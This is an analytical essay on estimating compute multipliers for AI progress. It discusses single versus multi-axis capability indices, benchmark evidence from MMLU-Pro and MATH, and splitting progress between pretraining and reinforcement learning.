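One study related the logit of each model's score to its training compute, its release period and its developer. Dividing the effect of a later period by the effect of a tenfold increase in compute gives the base-10 logarithm of the multiplier for progress shared by all developers. For the last period on MMLU-Pro, this is 0.692/0.789 = 0.877, so the multiplier is 10^0.877, or about 7.5. The variation that these three effects don't explain is specific to each model.

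| Quantity | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gain from the first period (to September 2023) to the last (from July 2024) | 7.5-fold | 11-fold |
| Efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after accounting for developer and period | 41-fold | 186-fold |

The shared gain is larger in mathematics, but the difference is well within the error. The standard errors that Mertens and colleagues report for MMLU-Pro imply a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 25-fold for the 7.5-fold gain, if the errors in the period and compute effects are independent. The choice of models matters more than the choice of benchmark. With only the 122 models from major developers, the gain on MMLU-Pro falls from 7.5-fold to about 2.2-fold.

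On MMLU-Pro, Microsoft's models were about 61 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Even models from the same developer could differ more than 40-fold. Comparing one old model with one new one is therefore a very noisy way to measure progress. If the model-specific differences follow a bell curve with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, the multiplier from a random pair will typically be wrong by a factor of about 8. A researcher would need to average about 26 independent pairs to reach the standard error of 0.4 in the worked example.

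The gap may be wider in mathematics because some developers concentrated on it, as Mertens and colleagues suggest, or because scores on MATH Level 5 contain more error. Some of those scores came from tests that showed the model four worked examples first, and others from tests that showed none. To separate the explanations, one could check whether the models that are unusually efficient on MMLU-Pro are also unusually efficient on MATH Level 5. A strong correlation would suggest that most of the variation is in general efficiency, which a single dimension can describe. The published results do not include this correlation, but Mertens and colleagues have released their data.

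The number of models also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because many models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data are modified versions of others. Mertens and colleagues assigned each modified version the compute of its original, and 211 original models supplied the training data sizes for 770 entries. An error in one original model's compute therefore affects all its descendants, on both benchmarks.

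Mertens and colleagues also tested whether models gained more from extra compute in later periods, as they would if savings grew with scale. A tenfold increase in compute raised the logit of the MMLU-Pro score by 0.64 in the first period and by 0.80 in the last. That is a 25% increase in the effect, the same as in the invented example above, where it produced multipliers of 3.2 and 10. But the difference of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance.

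### Why Epoch AI's domain indices cannot settle the question

Epoch AI scales each of its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so they can't be used to compare progress in the two skills.

Faster progress in one domain disappears from that domain's index because Epoch AI reuses the benchmark slopes it estimated for the general index. Suppose mathematical capability rises by 2 units whenever general capability rises by 1. Scores on mathematics benchmarks then rise twice as steeply with general capability as they would if the two rose at the same pace, so the logistic score model gives those benchmarks slopes that are twice as large. When Epoch AI uses these slopes to estimate mathematical capability, the estimate rises by 1 unit instead of 2, because the larger slopes already account for the faster progress.

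The indices can show a sudden jump in one domain, or one developer's models moving ahead of others in it. For example, GPT-6 Astra's high mathematics index is evidence about how that model compares with others, but it does not show that models across the field have improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses a separate mathematics index, built from results on individual questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and Mock AIME. This index can show whether progress in mathematics has sped up or slowed down. But its units are not comparable with those of the general index, so a rise of 10 points on the mathematics index and 5 on the general index would not mean that mathematics had improved twice as fast. To compare the two rises, a researcher would have to divide each by the rise that a given increase in training compute produces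 on the same index. This requires a family of models with known training compute and scores on both indices.

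## How many multipliers an accounting of progress needs

The right number of compute multipliers depends on what the accounting is for. One a year may be enough to describe how fast AI has improved since 2020, but describing what reinforcement learning contributed to coding last year requires more. The right number also depends on the data, because estimating more multipliers from the same scores makes each one less certain.

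### A long-run trend

A single index is most useful over long periods. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score about the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by linking benchmarks through models tested on several of them. Separate indices for each skill have fewer links. Epoch AI gives a model a general score if it has results on at least four benchmarks, but a mathematics score only if at least two of its mathematics results fall between 5% and 95%, so some models have a general score but no mathematics score.

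The index can also show changes in the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months. Growth in the time horizon also sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates the acceleration at 40%, compared with 90% for the index.

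Another reason Ho and colleagues used one scale was that few people had tried to link benchmarks in this way. They wanted to see whether the simplest version gave informative results before anyone built a more complicated one.

A constant gap between two skills has little effect on a long-run trend. If models are always three months further ahead in software engineering than in mathematics, both skills still improve at the same rate. A difference in rates is more serious because it compounds. If the yearly multiplier is 10 for mathematics and 3 for knowledge, the five-year multipliers are 100,000 and 243. Using the geometric mean, about 5.5 per year, for both skills gives about 4,900 over five years, which understates progress in mathematics by a factor of 20 and overstates progress in knowledge by the same factor.

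Another objection is that "overall capability" depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's method gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more information about the models' ranking, and these may not be the ones that matter most to users. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If they do, the index would overstate those models' capability, and a multiplier based on it would overstate how much compute their methods save.

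### A forecast for one skill

Forecasters can predict a model's software engineering skill by extrapolating that skill directly or by first predicting the model's general capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods spanning these two approaches. The one-step methods predicted an agent's benchmark score from training compute or release date. The two-step methods first predicted a general measure, such as the first principal component of scores on many benchmarks, and then used it to predict the agent's score.

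Even when a skill has its own multiplier, the overall multiplier may give a better forecast for that skill because it can be estimated more precisely. Suppose the true log-multiplier for software engineering is 0.5 above the overall figure. A researcher estimates the overall figure from many benchmarks, with a standard error of 0.3, and the software engineering figure from only a few, with a standard error of 0.8. Using the overall figure for software engineering gives a typical error of √(0.3² + 0.5²), or 0.58, which is a factor of 1.8. Using the skill's own figure gives a typical error of 0.8, or a factor of 2.2.

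With four times as much independent data on software engineering, the skill's standard error would fall to 0.4, equivalent to a factor of 1.5, and a separate multiplier would be better than the overall one. A compromise is to move the skill's estimate towards the overall estimate, and to move it further when the skill has less data.

This calculation applies to the typical model. For a particular developer's models, the general index can be wrong in a predictable direction. Given the pattern Epoch AI found in Claude models, a forecast of the next Claude model's software engineering performance based only on its general score would probably be too low.

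### Credit for a single innovation

An average across skills is most misleading for measuring what one innovation contributed. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, adding code to the training data had a multiplier above 1 for programming and below 1 for much of mathematics. An average of the two could be near 1, suggesting that the change had no effect.

The multiplier also depends on which compute the researcher counts. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho, in his newsletter for Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with about 3% of the compute. This suggests a 30- to 40-fold reduction in compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so the reduction applies only to a developer who already has it. The figure is also a little too high as a multiplier, because BERT's own method could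 have reached DistilBERT's slightly lower capability with less compute than BERT used.

An innovation's multiplier can also depend on which other innovations are already in use. Suppose a better pretraining method has a multiplier of 3 on its own, a better reinforcement learning method has a multiplier of 2 on its own, and the two together have a multiplier of 12. If the developer introduced the pretraining method first, pretraining contributed a factor of 3 and reinforcement learning a factor of 4. In the opposite order, reinforcement learning contributed 2 and pretraining 6. Such an interaction could easily occur, since reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. The total is 12 either way, so the order doesn't affect estimates of the long-run trend. But anyone measuring the contributions of individual innovations has to state the order or report the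 combined multiplier.

### Dimensions and directions of improvement

The number of capability dimensions limits how many multipliers an account can need. In the formula for several capabilities, a benchmark's log-multiplier is γ·Δν / γ·θ, where γ is the benchmark's loadings, Δν is the shift at fixed compute and θ is the compute slope. Let m₁ be the multiplier on a benchmark that depends only on the first axis, so that log m₁ = Δν₁/θ₁, and define m₂, m₃ and so on in the same way. If extra compute improves every axis, the log-multiplier of any benchmark is

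log m = w₁ log m₁ + w₂ log m₂ + …, where w₁ = γ₁θ₁ / γ·θ

Each weight is the share of a benchmark's gain from extra compute that comes through one axis, so the benchmark's weights add up to 1. A hundred benchmarks could each have a different multiplier, but with four axes, four multipliers would determine them all.

An account may need fewer than that, because methods may not have improved in four different directions. The table shows invented multipliers for three skills over two years:

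| How methods improve | Year | Agentic work | Science | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like extra compute | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| With a constant tilt | 1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| | 2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| With a changing tilt | 1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| | 2 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

If better methods work like extra compute, one multiplier a year describes all three skills. If they instead favour agentic work to the same degree every year, the other two skills share a multiplier and the agentic multiplier is always its square. One number a year is still enough, provided the account also states this rule.

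If the tilt changes, the rule for the first year fails in the second. If every later year is some mixture of these two years, two numbers a year are enough to describe progress in all three skills. The account needs a third number only if progress on puzzles also begins to vary independently. Factor analysis of scores can therefore suggest the maximum number of multipliers, but not how many a year of progress has actually required.

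### A model with four axes

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published the most direct attempt to replace the single index with several. It extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four skills and gave every estimate an uncertainty range. In its model, as in the multidimensional logistic model, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. An intermediate version converged only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well.

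The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it and on almost nothing else:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), VPCT (predicting where a ball will fall) |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP (chemistry and biology), GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long tasks) |
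| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, ARC from the research institute AI2, BoolQ (older question-answering tests) |

These axes partly agree with earlier results. Agentic tasks are separate from vision and from advanced mathematics, as in Epoch AI's component analysis. The studies of older models mostly separated mathematics from knowledge, but here FrontierMath shares an axis with tests of scientific knowledge. If this grouping is right, the running example, with one multiplier for mathematics and another for knowledge, may describe older models better than current ones.

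The data are very thin for a model of this kind. Only 6% of the cells in the table had scores, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the lab fitted the model without further assumptions, different runs found two different sets of axes. It then added two assumptions:

- Nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, were among the test-takers. Where the ranking was obvious, the lab required the more expert group to be at least as good on every skill.
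- Within a series such as Claude Opus, the lab expected each release to improve on the one before, by more if more time had passed. The scores could override this expectation.

The runs still produced different axes when the lab made only the assumption about people, but all ten produced the same four when it made both assumptions. When the lab tried three axes with both assumptions, the runs split into two groups again. This is a reason to prefer four axes to three in this table, but it is weak evidence that models have four underlying skills, because the runs' agreement depends on what the lab assumed.

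The ten runs that produced the same axes still differed in where they placed the groups of people and some of the language models. Four runs placed the groups of people an average of 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis and 1.58 units higher on Legacy QA than the other six did. They also placed nine small models from 2023 and 2024 lower on the agentic axis, and nine older models from 2022 and 2023 higher. Both versions fit the scores equally well. The choice between them doesn't affect the leading models, but it matters for a multiplier, which compares new methods with old ones. In the four-run version, agentic progress from the older nine models to the newer nine looks slower.

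If a recent model has few scores on an axis, its estimated gain there comes largely from the assumption that releases improve. In the extreme case of Legacy QA, no leading model has scores on the eight benchmarks that define the axis most purely, and the models that do, from mid-2024 or earlier, mostly scored around 90% already. The lab left Legacy QA out of its forecasts for that reason. The axis can't provide a multiplier for recent progress either, so at most three multipliers remain.

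The forecasts do show a difference between types of task that a single index would hide. In late August 2026, the lab estimated that the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks and would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, it expected them to reach the level of a single expert by spring 2027. Both dates have wide margins, and the forecasts were made before that autumn's models were released. They also track performance only over time, so they don't separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute.

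### How much of the improvement comes from including people

The strongest evidence for four axes comes from a test in which the lab estimated how well each statistical model would predict a score left out of the data. The four-axis model beat the one-axis model by about 1,000 (standard error 33) and beat a four-axis model without the added assumptions by 107 (standard error 18). Tests of this kind normally add up the log probabilities a model gives to the left-out scores. If there were 2,000 scores, a gain of 1,000 would mean that the four-axis model made the typical left-out score about 1.6 times as probable as the one-axis model did.

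A gain of 30 standard errors is too large to be chance, but part of it may not come from differences between language models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and VPCT and score close to chance on GPQA, while many language models do the opposite. One axis can't rank people above models on some tests and below them on others. The lab therefore dropped eight benchmarks that are easy for people when it built its single index, but it restored them for the comparison with four axes, so the one-axis model was bound to do badly.

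The human scores alone probably can't account for the whole gain. If the nine groups had about six scores each, like the average test-taker, there would be 54 human scores, and each would have to add about 18.5 to the total. The four-axis model would therefore have to make each score roughly 100 million times as probable. But the human scores can also affect the result indirectly, because each benchmark has its own noise level. A one-axis model that can't fit the human scores on ARC-AGI has to assume more noise there, so it also predicts the language models' ARC-AGI scores less precisely.

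Compute multipliers depend only on differences between language models, so the relevant comparison would leave out the people and fit one, two and four axes to the same language model scores. The two-axis fit is needed because two axes might capture most of the improvement. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the gain of 1,000 is good evidence that one axis can't describe both people and language models, but weaker evidence about how many axes language models need on their own.

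### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Accounts can also divide progress by training stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for concentrating on pretraining because most other techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a large body of data. He proposes that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models. If he is right, pretraining loss could be nearly the only number an account of progress needs.

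Kaplan replied by comparing loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are some of the figures, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
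| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A lower loss is better, but the two companies' losses are not comparable because the companies measured them on different text. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

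Within each company's models, the index can rise a long way while loss stays the same. From GPT-4o to o1, the index rose by 15.5 points with no change in loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a much lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Reasoning training and larger model size therefore changed the two measures in different proportions, so describing progress on both takes at least two numbers.

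A rough conversion shows how much the multiplier depends on the measure. In the LLaMA families that Ho and colleagues used, capability rose by about 4 index points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute. At that rate, 15.5 points would equal a nearly 50-fold increase in compute. For the same step, loss would give a multiplier of 1 if the two models used the same pretraining compute, and Ho and Berg estimated about 9 on GPQA Diamond. The figure of 50 is the least reliable of the three, since it applies a rate from one company's base models to another company's reasoning models, and part of o1's gain comes from longer reasoning when it answers.

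The relationship between loss and the index also changes over time. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, it rose by 4.8 points while loss fell by 0.011. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that loss at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. According to 机器之心, METR found that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index had not sped up by nearly as much.

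Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's curve that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss. However, he notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer during this period, which may have affected the curve, and that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

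Pretraining methods can also improve while the loss curve stays flat. If a later model reached GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, pretraining would have a multiplier of 10.

Separate multipliers for each training stage show where a gain came from, while separate multipliers for skills such as mathematics and coding show what improved. Neither split is necessary for measuring a long-run trend in overall capability, as long as the measure includes both stages. The split by stage matters for crediting an innovation, because loss does not capture any of the gains from reinforcement learning. It also matters for a forecast if developers may expand one stage faster than the other.

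The main obstacle to a split by stage is the lack of compute data. Ho says in his newsletter that developers publish too little about their compute use after pretraining for anyone to establish a trend. Kaplan adds that the total for a single training run leaves out the large amount of compute used for experiments and synthetic data. For now, developers can report the gain from each stage in index points more easily than outsiders can convert it into a multiplier.

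### When developers change priorities

Multipliers that agree today could separate later if the "contingent" explanation of the general factor is right.

Suppose a developer divides its effort equally between software engineering and science, and each skill has a yearly multiplier of 5. The developer then shifts to three-quarters software engineering and one-quarter science. If the skills are separate and each log-multiplier is proportional to the effort spent on that skill, the multipliers become about 11 and 2.2. If both skills depend on one ability that benefits equally from either kind of work, as in the "deep" explanation, both multipliers stay at 5. Before the shift, one multiplier would be sufficient by the heterogeneity test in either case.

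Developers can make such a change quickly. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or simulated tasks for a model to practise, and a developer can choose how many to devote to each skill. Rules could also change priorities. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. If that training helps most on tasks with answers a program can check, multipliers for mathematics and coding could rise while those for other skills fell behind. A single multiplier estimated before the limit would then be wrong for both groups of skills.

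A single multiplier is therefore safer for forecasting the next year than the next decade, even though a single index is otherwise most useful for measuring the long-run trend. Publishing the scores for each skill alongside the index reduces the risk, because a researcher can average separate multipliers but can't recover them from the average.
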